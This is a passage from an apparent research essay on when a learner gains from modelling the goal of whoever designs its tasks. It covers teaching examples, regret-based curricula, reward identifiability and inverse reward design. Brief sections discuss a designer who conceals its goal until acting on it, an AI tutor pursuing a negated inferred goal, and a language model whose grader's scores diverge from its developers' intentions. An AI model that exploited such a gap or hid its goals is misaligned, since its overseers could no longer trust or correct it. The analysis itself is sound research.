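p(example | concept) ∝ p(learner believes concept | example)^α.

As α approaches zero, the teacher's choice becomes random sampling from the examples that fit the concept. With a very large α, the teacher uses only the most convincing examples. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. A learner that knows about the teacher's preference can draw stronger conclusions. The teacher can then take those conclusions into account, and so on until further rounds change nothing.

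Suppose the only candidates are the even numbers and the powers of two, equally likely, and the first round's example is 16. If 16 was drawn at random, the odds are 8.3 to 1 in favour of powers of two. But a teacher who had even numbers in mind would tend to avoid 16, because it would leave an ordinary learner only 11% confident in the right answer. Under the formula, such a teacher chooses 16 only 0.24% of the time, compared with 2% for a random draw. This raises the odds to 69 to 1, so the example provides 6.1 bits of evidence instead of 3.1. A second round raises the odds to more than 500 to 1.

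Considering how the teacher picks examples helps a learner work out the concept, but it helps much less with predicting the next example. Once the learner knows the concept is even numbers, expecting this teacher's choices instead of random draws saves only 0.12 bits per example. Knowing the concept itself saves 1 bit per example for even numbers and about 4 bits for powers of two.

Teaching has a larger effect on the examples in another game. Shafto and colleagues asked students to teach the position of a rectangle on a board by marking points inside or outside it. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points inside were in the corners, and 97% of those outside were near the edge. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, which learners who had picked their own points did not do.

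By a rough calculation, knowing about the corners would save half a bit on each inside point. A direct model could learn about the corners with one parameter, so it would soon be the shorter model for rectangles alone. A model of the teacher's aim is more useful when the type of concept changes. The same formula also predicted which examples people chose when teaching causal systems and categories built around a typical member, neither of which have corners.

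Simple counts do badly on examples chosen to teach, because their order can matter. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied how people teach regular expressions, which are patterns that match certain strings of text. Helpful examples came in clusters, so they were not exchangeable, and the clusters made the patterns much easier to learn.

### What infants infer from how someone picks examples

Infants seem sensitive to how examples are sampled before they can talk much. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested 130 infants aged about 15 months. An experimenter took blue balls from a clear-fronted box of blue and yellow balls and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then handed the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it.

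The ratio in the table is the probability of the sample if all the balls squeak, divided by its probability if only the blue ones do. A low ratio means the infant has good reason to expect a yellow ball to be silent.

| What the infant saw | Ratio in the model | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| Three blue balls from a mostly blue box | 0.59 | 80% |
| Three blue balls from a mostly yellow box | 0.03 | 33% (38% in a repeat) |
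| Two blue balls from a mostly yellow box | 0.12 | 47% |
| One blue ball from a mostly yellow box | 0.40 | 82% |
| Three blue balls shaken out of a mostly yellow box | 1.00 | 76% |
| Three blue balls carefully picked from a mostly blue box | 0.42 | 73% |

The ratio is βⁿ / (α + βⁿ(1 − α)), where β is the share of blue balls in the box, n is the number drawn and α here is the prior probability that the experimenter picks only from balls that squeak. With no cue about how she picks, α is 0.5. Three blue balls from a box that is one-quarter blue give a ratio of 0.0156/0.508, or 0.03, which is about 5 bits of evidence that only blue balls squeak. When the balls fell out of the box, α was 0 and the sample gave no evidence. When the experimenter took out one ball and squeezed it six times, 82% of infants still squeezed the yellow ball, so repeated squeezing doesn't explain the results.

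The experiment doesn't show that the infants thought the experimenter was teaching them. Gweon and colleagues say that a model in which she draws the sample to teach makes qualitatively the same predictions here. They also couldn't tell whether infants assume that people pick selectively or infer this from the sample. Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, object that the model's small set of hypotheses is arbitrary and count more than 7,500 other reasonable models. This weakens the case for the model's formula, but infants did respond differently to the same three squeaking balls depending on how the balls left the box.

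### The cost of wrongly assuming a teacher

If teaching makes each example stronger evidence, a learner that wrongly assumes it is being taught will become too confident. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared this mistake with the opposite one. In their example, a robot watches a person to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. When it is, someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while someone who wants to teach the robot always uses the grass. A robot that sees the person on the pavement will put the odds that the grass is forbidden at 2 to 1 if it assumes no teaching, and will be certain of it if it assumes teaching.

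Milli and Dragan call a person *pedagogic* if they act to inform the robot, and *literal* if they simply pursue their objective. A literal robot assumes a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one. For any game in which the robot and the person share the same payoff, they proved this ranking from best to worst:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
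3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot.

The proof takes three steps. A pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. A literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth. It follows that a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching (the fourth pair) never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person is not (the second).

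The number game shows a similar asymmetry. If the learner knows that the concept is even numbers, expecting a teacher when the draws are random loses 0.22 bits per example, while expecting random draws when a teacher chooses the examples loses 0.12. With a teacher who reasons one round further, the losses are 0.56 and 0.17 bits.

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others lost them points. Some knew that a learner would watch them. The literal robot identified the safe colours more accurately than the pedagogic robot in both groups, although the difference was not statistically significant among people who were trying to teach. One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those who were trying to teach, whereas the literal model fit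 better for 89.7% of the others. But this explains only part of the result, because when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's.

Giving the pedagogic robot a more predictive model of people didn't help either. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals, and their counterexample can be restated with tutors. Suppose half of all tutors want drill and half want exam success. In nine exercises, the drill tutors set A twice and B once, and the exam tutors set B twice and C four times. In both of the models being compared, a drill tutor sets A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. For an exam tutor, the probabilities of B and C are 1/3 and 2/3 in model 1, but 2/3 and 1/3 in model 2. Model 1 predicts the exercises better when the tutors'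 goals are unknown, encoding all nine in 14.3 bits, compared with 16.5 for model 2. Yet model 2 is slightly better at identifying the tutors, needing a total of 2.75 bits to specify which kind of tutor set each exercise, compared with 3 for model 1.

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) describe a related trade-off in children. Instruction helps them quickly learn what the teacher is showing, but it narrows the range of hypotheses they consider.

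### A curriculum that reacts to the learner

In *unsupervised environment design*, one program invents training levels, such as mazes, for another program that is learning to solve them. The level designer in the method of Dennis and colleagues, called PAIRED, tries to maximise the learner's *regret*:

regret = best achievable score − learner's score.

Nobody knows the best achievable score in advance, so a second agent, the antagonist, attempts the same maze. The gap between its score and the learner's estimates regret, and both the level designer and the antagonist train to widen it. The designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, which both agents fail, or for a very easy one, which both solve. It does best with mazes that the antagonist can solve and the learner can't, so the mazes have to get harder as the learner improves. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes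 the result as a curriculum along the boundary of the learner's abilities. By contrast, a designer that only tries to minimise the learner's score tends to build mazes with no route to the goal.

This designer has a goal and responds to the learner, but the learner may not need a goal model to predict it. Suppose there are three kinds of maze, all solvable, and the learner solves 95% of the first kind, 50% of the second and 5% of the third. If solving a maze scores 1, the regrets are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, so the designer sets the third kind. The learner can make the same prediction from its own record, using the rule "I get whatever I am worst at". Given that record, the goal is redundant by the earlier test, and the rule is shorter than a goal model because it needs no planner.

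The rule fails on mazes that can't be solved. The learner's success rate is zero on an impossible maze and may also be zero on a very hard one, but regret is above zero only on the hard one. A goal model that can check whether a maze has a solution will predict which of the two appears. A direct model could learn the same distinction from examples if it records whether each maze is solvable.

Later methods strengthen the case for the direct model. As *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) explains, designers without access to the best policy must approximate regret, and some use a score based on the learner's own errors. One such score, described in *TRACED* (2025), averages how much better an episode went than the learner expected, ignoring results that were worse than expected. Another objective, *learnability*, is p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate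 on a level. The three kinds of maze above score 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05, so a designer that maximises learnability would set the middle kind instead of the hardest.

These substitutes can differ a lot from the stated goal. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and they propose one that does better. *No Regrets* (2024) showed that two common regret scores correlate poorly with learnability, according to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which itself uses learnability. A learner that models such a designer as maximising true regret would therefore carry this error into its predictions for every level. It would predict better by learning the score that the program computes.

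Knowing the goal can still help when a reactive curriculum gets stuck. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that once the learner has reduced its worst-case regret as far as possible, a regret-maximising designer keeps setting levels where regret can't be reduced further. Learning then stagnates, even if the learner could still improve on other levels. A goal model would correctly predict that these levels continue, whereas a rule that expects easier tasks after repeated failure would predict a change. A table of counts would also pick up the repetition before long.

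### A change in the designer's circumstances

Suppose that after 500 exercises in the four kinds of arithmetic, the school adds negative numbers to the test and tells the tutor. The next ten exercises are all on negative numbers. A table of counts with a spare column for a new kind needs 9 bits for the first of them and 68 bits for all ten, because the counts from the earlier exercises still dominate. A better direct model would restart its counts after the first surprise and need about 17 bits for all ten. A goal model that uses the announcement to give negative numbers a probability of 90% needs 1.5 bits.

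The goal model therefore saves about 15 bits compared with the better direct model, but only once per change, because the direct model soon predicts as well from its new counts. It would take 20 such changes to offset a 300-bit planner. A learner that already has a planner benefits from the first change onward.

A direct model can also learn from repeated announcements. If the school always writes "the test will now include" followed by a topic, the rule "expect whatever the notice names" is very short and works for topics that have never come up. The goal is needed when the kind of change is new. If the school decides to allow calculators in the test, its notice doesn't name any exercises, and the learner has no counts from earlier lessons to use. A model of a tutor who wants good test results can still predict less practice in carrying and more in deciding which sum to do.

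Such a forecast requires a planner that can represent the new situation. Kemp and colleagues make a similar point about drawing the first green marble from a new bag. A learner whose rule is "bags are uniform in colour" will expect more green, but a learner whose rule is "bags are all black or all white" cannot make a prediction. Their model could handle new colours only because they assumed it could classify a new colour as a colour. The goal model can also do worse if a tutor ignores the announcement about negative numbers and carries on as before. It then loses about 5 bits on the next exercise, compared with 2 for a table with even counts.

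### A designer who randomises or conceals

Some designers want to be unpredictable. An exam board might choose one of four topics at random each year so that nobody can prepare for just one. Anyone who knows this goal still needs 2 bits for each year's topic. They also know that the four topics are equally likely and that a run of geometry doesn't change the odds for next year, but they could learn the same from counts of past topics, using about 10 bits over 1,000 draws. Developers who use domain randomisation want a robot that copes with anything in the range, and unpredictable draws serve that purpose best, so the direct model is shorter again.

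A designer can also hide a goal by imitating someone with a different one. If the imitation is perfect, the designer sets exactly the tasks the other person would, so knowing the goal doesn't improve the forecast. A nearly perfect imitation makes the goal slow to infer, and knowing it improves the forecast only slightly. Suppose an ordinary tutor sets addition half the time, and a tutor who secretly wants fluency in addition sets it 55% of the time. Each exercise from the secretive tutor provides 0.007 bits of evidence about the goal on average, so it takes about 900 exercises to reach odds of 100 to 1. Knowing the goal from the start would have improved the forecast by the same 0.007 bits per exercise.

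A designer who perfectly conceals a goal for a time and then acts on it is like the two tutors who start out the same. Knowing the goal would save bits when the tasks change, but at that point the learner can rely only on its prior.

### What separates the streams

Four features account for most of the differences. The designer may react to the learner or to events. The stream may contain situations or tasks with no precedent. One purpose may take different forms. Data may be scarce in each context.

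| Stream | Reaction | Novelty | Variety of form | Shortage of data | Shorter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random draws | no | no | no | no | direct |
| One purpose in many formats | no | some | yes | yes | goal, unless a known feature marks the skill |
| Examples chosen to teach | to what the learner would infer | if the type of concept changes | some | yes | direct for one type of concept, goal across types |
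| Reactive curriculum | yes | little | little | no | direct, if the learner has its own scores |
| Changed circumstances | yes | yes | some | yes, after each change | goal, if changes are varied or the planner is already known |
| Randomised or concealed | no visible reaction | no | no | no | direct |

Reaction is the most obvious sign of a purposeful designer, but on its own it gives the goal model little advantage, since a direct model can capture it with a short rule about scores. Novelty helps the goal model more because it makes past counts useless, and a goal is one of the few things that carry over to a new situation. Variety of form splits the data among many contexts, so a direct model has too few examples in each, while the goal model can use every format as evidence about a shared purpose.

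## Whether the inferred goal is the designer's actual goal

When a goal model compresses a task stream well, its goal and planner together fit the tasks. The designer may have a different goal, because another goal paired with another planner can fit the same tasks just as well. For the tutor who set whichever kind of exercise the pupil was worst at, using the goal "pass the test" reduced the encoding of 24 exercises from 48 bits to 17.9. The goal "fail the test" can do about as well if it is paired with an odd enough planner.

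### Many pairs, one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out how far this ambiguity goes. They describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R, which gives a score to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation:

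p(R) = π.

A designer's actions are choices of task, so the designer's policy specifies which task they would set in any situation, including situations that never arise. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The observer can then predict every action, and the only open question is what the designer wants.

Their first result is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. With such a planner, the tutor's goal could be good weather. Code length seemed to rule out that goal earlier only because we had fixed the planner in advance. If the learner must also infer the planner, the goal is possible again.

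Suppose the tutor's policy is to set the kind of exercise with the lowest average mark. The natural explanation is that the tutor wants the pupil to pass the test and expects practice to help most where marks are low. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give four other pairs with exactly the same policy:

- The tutor wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner sets the kind with the lowest mark whatever the reward is.
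- The tutor wants to do what the tutor does. Setting the kind with the lowest mark earns 1 point, anything else earns 0, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- The tutor wants not to do it. Setting the kind with the lowest mark earns −1 point, anything else earns 0, and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.
- The tutor wants the pupil to fail. The planner, given any goal, does what would be best for the opposite goal.

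The first three are the *degenerate pairs*. The fourth negates both the planner and the reward function in the natural explanation. The planner −p treats every reward function as its opposite, so the two minus signs cancel and (−p)(−R) = p(R).

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to take the simplest, which is also what minimum description length recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K). Their argument has two steps. Any program for a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add one short instruction, "run the planner on the reward function". And any program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair if we add another short instruction, such as "give 1 point for whatever this policy does". Therefore

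K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c,

where c is the length of the added instructions, a few lines of code in any ordinary programming language.

Penalising running time doesn't help much, because the planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered a rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a pair that combines two of them, using one in half of all situations and the other in the rest, could still satisfy the rule.

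So the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum. Simplicity misleads a learner only if the intended pair is further from the minimum, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. One of their reasons is that an accurate planner has to include the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people's judgments about which choices are mistakes differ between cultures and even from one occasion to the next, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from errors despite a very long search.

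These reasons show that the intended pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the degenerate pairs. Any bias that affects behaviour has to appear in every description of that behaviour, including the degenerate ones. If people choose by working out what serves their goals, the shortest program for their policy may be the intended pair itself. The first degenerate pair would then be "does whatever a tutor who wanted the pupil to pass would do, but wants nothing", which is longer. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, a pair that is ten bits longer has odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it. Physics allows a similar construction, since one could always replace the laws of nature with a single law that the observed events happen, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless there.

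Armstrong and Mindermann argue more convincingly that the intended pair contains information the policy lacks. If a tutor sets easy puzzles every Friday, the policy includes the puzzles but not whether they are a lapse or something the tutor values. The conjecture has been neither proved nor disproved.

The negated pair is a harder problem because its description is no longer than the original's. "Wants wrong answers" is as short as "wants right answers", and "picks the least effective exercise" is as short as "picks the most effective". Evidence can't separate the two pairs either, because they assign the same probability to each exercise. A learner that starts out 95% confident that the tutor wants the pupil to pass will still be 95% confident after ten thousand exercises.

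Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice will call his bet if she wants money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. She will also call if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call is therefore consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. Examining how she decided could reveal her goal, but only if the observer knows what each step in her brain represents.

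None of this harms a learner that only forecasts. All compatible pairs give the same forecast in every situation, so the goal model keeps its whole advantage in bits. But the choice of pair matters if someone uses the goal for another purpose. Suppose a school gives an AI tutor the inferred goal to pursue with better planning. The tutor will teach well if that is the natural goal, but will try to make the pupil fail if it is the negated one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, for any policy the tutor follows, some reward function that it can't rule out makes its shortfall at least half of the largest possible.

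### When the observed tasks cover only some situations

A real learner sees only the tasks a designer set in the situations that came up, not the whole policy. Pairs that agree on all of those tasks may disagree in other situations. This matters for prediction too, because a goal model was supposed to have its biggest advantage when circumstances change.

The ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the planner exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem for inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour. For a standard model of a slightly random planner, behaviour identifies the reward only up to added terms of the form

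Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)],

where Φ is any score for situations, s is the present situation, s′ is the next one and γ is the weight on the future. However much data the learner has, it can't tell which of these terms to include.

For example, suppose one tutor wants the pupil to know as much as possible at the end of term, while another values each exercise by how much exercises of that kind usually add to a pupil's knowledge. The usual gains add up to the expected knowledge at the end of term, so both tutors rank every course of exercises the same way. Then the pupil switches to a textbook that already drills column sums, so further column sums add nothing. The first tutor stops setting them, but the second continues. A learner predicting the exercises, whose prior gave only 5% to the correct goal, loses 4.3 bits on its first forecast after the change.

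Knowing the goal may also not be enough to predict what an agent will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome. The observer knows this goal, and knows that the AI correctly predicts what each treatment does in ordinary patients. Hospitals then start using the AI on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper constructs two models of the world that agree on everything observed so far. Under one, the new patients do well 20% of the time with the first treatment and 80% with the second. Under the other, they do well 80% of the time with the first and 40% with the second. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learned, and the observer can't tell which from its past choices.

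Past behaviour still narrows the range. In this example, it limits the second treatment's expected advantage, as the AI sees it, to between −0.4 and 0.8, compared with a range of −1 to 1 without observations. Bellot and colleagues prove more generally when an observer can rule out a decision in a new setting, and this tends to be easier if the new conditions were already common in the old data. Similarly, a learner that knows what a tutor wants would also need to know what the tutor believes about calculators to predict the exercises the tutor sets once calculators arrive. In a goal model, those beliefs are part of the planner.

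### Bringing in assumptions about the planner

People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. The simplest is that people mostly do what serves their goals, which rules out the tutor who wants failure but always does the opposite of what would cause it.

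Most methods in inverse reinforcement learning assume a specific planner, meaning a rule for how people's goals lead to their actions. One common planner always takes the best action, and another takes better actions more often, with some random error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that people also make systematic errors, so every such planner is wrong in practice. For instance, many people put off unpleasant work in a way that a constant discount on the future doesn't explain. If a tutor keeps postponing fractions until the week before the test, a method that allows only for random errors may infer that the tutor doesn't care about fractions.

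How much harm a wrong planner does depends on whether a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong planner caused large errors, though the errors shrank as the planner became more realistic. Better prediction alone doesn't guarantee a smaller error in the goal, as Milli and Dragan's counterexample with drill and exam tutors showed. One alternative is to learn the planner from data before inferring rewards, but Skalse and Abate report that the 2019 study that pioneered this approach met significant practical difficulties.

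The more recent *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits the goal and the planner together but allows only certain kinds of error. The researchers gave language models 24 personas, each with stated priorities about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these priorities conflict, such as sharing a common resource. The researchers estimated the weights on the four priorities along with a planner that could undervalue the future, look only one step ahead, repeat earlier moves or make random lapses.

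This predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning did, and a model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. The estimated weights broadly matched the personas, though they differed in specific ways between language models and between games. Abels and colleagues measured preferences with 15 standard tests from economics and psychology, but these preferences didn't consistently predict play in the games. The researchers could check the inferred priorities against the instructions they had written, which an observer of an ordinary designer can't do.

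These results don't contradict the theorem, because every allowed planner pursues its goal imperfectly and none pursues the opposite. They suggest that a modest normative assumption can help a lot in inferring goals when it is roughly true.

### Watching the designer in more settings

Another reply is to collect more varied evidence, which works well when the planner is known. Skalse and Abate describe earlier work showing that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity in the reward. For example, the learner could tell apart the two tutors who rank ordinary courses alike as soon as it saw them teach a pupil for whom column sums add nothing.

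Varied settings don't help in the same way when the planner is unknown. The negated pair matches the natural one in every setting, and so do the degenerate pairs, since a policy already specifies behaviour in every setting. New settings can also raise new questions of interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a person whose behaviour changes under manipulation. The person may now have a different goal and pursue it rationally, or the goal may be the same and someone has overridden the person's planning. If a tutor starts setting a publisher's worksheets after a persuasive sales visit, both explanations predict the worksheets, and both predict that the tutor would have kept setting the old exercises without the visit.

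### A prior over intentions

A third approach is to learn which goals are common. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to infer rewards from demonstrations of many related tasks. They looked for starting weights that would produce a good reward function for a new task after a few adjustments based on a few demonstrations. These weights act roughly like a prior, because they let the network reach some goals more quickly than others.

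The first test used maps containing three objects picked from a hundred, which allows 161,700 combinations. One object was the target, the other two were obstacles, and the demonstrator preferred dirt to grass. After seeing demonstrations on one map, the network had to infer a reward that still worked when the objects had moved. The learned prior performed well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even for objects that had never appeared in training. Learning the reward from scratch took 20 or more demonstrations to do as well.

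The second test used simulated houses, seen from a first-person view. Some tasks were to reach an object or a room, and others were to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The table gives success rates on new tasks after five demonstrations, except in the last row.

| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Reaching, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Reaching, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
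| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Inferring the reward from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Inferring it after ordinary pre-training | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| Inferring it with the learned prior | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| Learned prior, no demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

Copying actions, which is a direct model, almost never succeeded at carrying tasks. Part of the difference comes from the planner, which had a model of how movement in the house worked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a goal. The learned prior added about 10 percentage points on carrying tasks in familiar houses and 8 in new ones. Ordinary pre-training on the same tasks made the results slightly worse, so the benefit came from training the network specifically to adapt to new goals.

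This is good evidence that experience with many designers can make it quicker to infer a new designer's goal. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because Xu and colleagues used the same planner throughout and assumed that the demonstrators followed it. With the opposite planner, the same training would have produced a prior over the opposite goals and equally good predictions of behaviour. The method also relies on new tasks coming from the same population as the old ones, so it may fail for a designer with an unusual aim.

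### When the designer states a goal

Some designers say what they want, or write it down as a reward function. People write such statements with particular situations in mind, so *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the goal itself.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only dirt, grass and the target, so her reward scores only those three. The robot later comes across lava. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through, because the reward doesn't penalise lava. A robot that knows she tested the reward only on maps without lava can infer that a reward penalising lava would have led to exactly the same behaviour there, so her choice is no evidence that she doesn't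 mind lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a formula. A designer with true reward weights w is more likely to state a reward r if r leads to behaviour that scores well under w in the training setting:

P(r | w) ∝ exp(β · w · φ(r)).

Here φ(r) lists how much of each terrain the robot is expected to cross in training if it follows r, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ(r) is zero for every r Alice could have written. Any weight she privately gives lava is multiplied by zero, so her statement contains no information about lava, and the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior.

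The robot then plans cautiously by drawing several reward functions from its posterior and choosing a route that does well under the worst of them. In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test map, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, because nothing in training favoured one sensor over the other. Both robots did worse when Alice defined her reward through a program that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target, while the cautious robot had to work out its uncertainty about rewards from terrain that the program had already classified.

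The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead has the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then treats all of them as evidence about one true reward. A reward written for driving in clear weather may leave out slowing down on wet roads, but one written for rain probably won't. The true reward may also depend on things the designer had no way to state, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards need not be the same as the set of rewards the designer can choose from.

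Inverse reward design still needs an assumption about the planner, which here is the way the designer chooses what to write. Reversing the signs of both β and w leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so the statement fits equally well with a designer who has the opposite goal and tends to choose statements that serve it badly. Taking β to be positive excludes that designer. The formula also treats the gap between r and w as a mistake, though a designer might leave one on purpose, as when a tutor demands 90% in the hope of getting 80%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention earlier work showing that for a robot with limited abilities, the best reward to state can differ from the designer's true objective.

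### Intended goal, stated reward and scoring procedure

In the lava example, a learner might confuse three things. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants, including in situations the designer hasn't thought of. The *stated reward* is what the designer wrote or said. The *scoring procedure* is whatever produces the scores, including its errors.

| | Alice's robot | An online arithmetic course |
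|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Reach the target, stay off the grass and avoid lava | Pupils understand arithmetic |
| Stated reward | Points for the target and for dirt, a penalty for grass | "Answer 80% of the questions correctly" |
| Scoring procedure | Sensors and software that classify each patch of ground, then look up its points | A program that compares the typed answer with a stored one |

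The first two differ on lava because Alice left it out. The scoring procedure differs from both because the software gives lava an arbitrary score that she didn't choose.

The best predictor of the next tasks depends on what selects them. Suppose a pupil types "1 024" with a space, and the marking program marks it wrong because the stored answer is "1024". The pupil's marks for large numbers fall even though the answers are right. If software chooses exercises from the recorded marks, it will keep setting large-number exercises. A learner that models the course designer's purpose might give each of these a probability of only 10% and lose 3.3 bits each time, while a learner that models the marking program might give it 90% and lose 0.15 bits. If a human tutor instead reads the pupil's answers before choosing the next exercise, the losses are reversed.

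Until somebody types a space, all three objects predict the same exercises, so the learner's choice between them depends on its prior. A language model in training may face the same ambiguity, because its grader's scores can match its developer's intentions on almost every task. The useful evidence comes from the rare cases where a right answer scores badly or a wrong one scores well, rather than from more ordinary tasks. The learner can use this evidence only if it can recognize those cases.

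## What trained networks learn about the source of their tasks

The fourth premise of the argument was that training finds short descriptions. Researchers can test this directly by training networks on a finite set of tasks drawn from a known distribution. A network can either store every task, which takes more bits as the set grows, or learn the distribution, whose description stays the same length.

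### Storing the tasks or learning their distribution

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights drawn from a bell curve. Each example consisted of eight numbers and their weighted sum, with some noise added to the sum. The network received up to 16 examples of a task and had to predict each sum from the examples before it. They fixed the set of tasks in advance, so the same lists of weights recurred with fresh examples.

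They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. One assumes that the hidden weights are one of the lists in the training set, and it is the best possible predictor on the training tasks. The other assumes only that the weights came from the bell curve, and it is the best possible predictor on new tasks. This second predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits weights to the examples while keeping the weights small.

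With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved as if only those tasks existed, doing very well on them and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold number of tasks, training on more examples per task brought a network closer to the predictor that assumes only the training tasks exist. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the other predictor would have had a lower training loss. The threshold was about 2,900 tasks (2^11.5) for a small four-layer transformer and between 16,000 and 33,000 (2^14 to 2^15) for a larger eight-layer one. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, while making the small transformer deeper or wider raised it.

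Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks were storing all the training tasks but too imprecisely to tell them apart. They blurred the first predictor by replacing each stored task with a small bell curve around it. The networks still did better on new tasks than the best blurred version. They concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain the networks' behaviour.

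Description length offers an explanation. With 2^15 tasks, the first predictor has to store 262,144 weights, while ridge regression needs only a formula and the noise level. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, developed this idea into an equation. They call the first kind of predictor the *memorising predictor* and the second the *generalising predictor*, and they compared them in three settings:

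- **Urns.** The network receives a sequence of coloured balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next colour. The memorising predictor works out which of the training urns it is. The generalising predictor uses the colour counts, with one added to each, like the counting rule for the tutor's exercises.
- **Regression.** This is much the same as in the earlier study.
- **Classification.** The network receives a series of noisy items with labels, then a noisy copy of one of the items, and predicts its label. The memorising predictor relies on labels stored during training, while the generalising predictor finds the matching item in the series and copies its label.

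Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a contest between the two predictors. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

γ · N¹⁻ᵅ · ΔL − ln 2 · (K(mem)ᵝ − K(gen)ᵝ).

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the other predictor's. K is the complexity of each predictor, which the researchers estimated by compressing its code and data with ordinary software and taking the smallest result. The network's forecast is the average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds.

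Like the break-even calculation for goal models, the formula trades off a saving that grows with the data against a fixed penalty for a longer description. The main difference is the exponent. For an ideal Bayesian, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, but here it grows more slowly because the loss of neural networks tends to fall as a power of the amount of training. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the evidence would take four times as much training.

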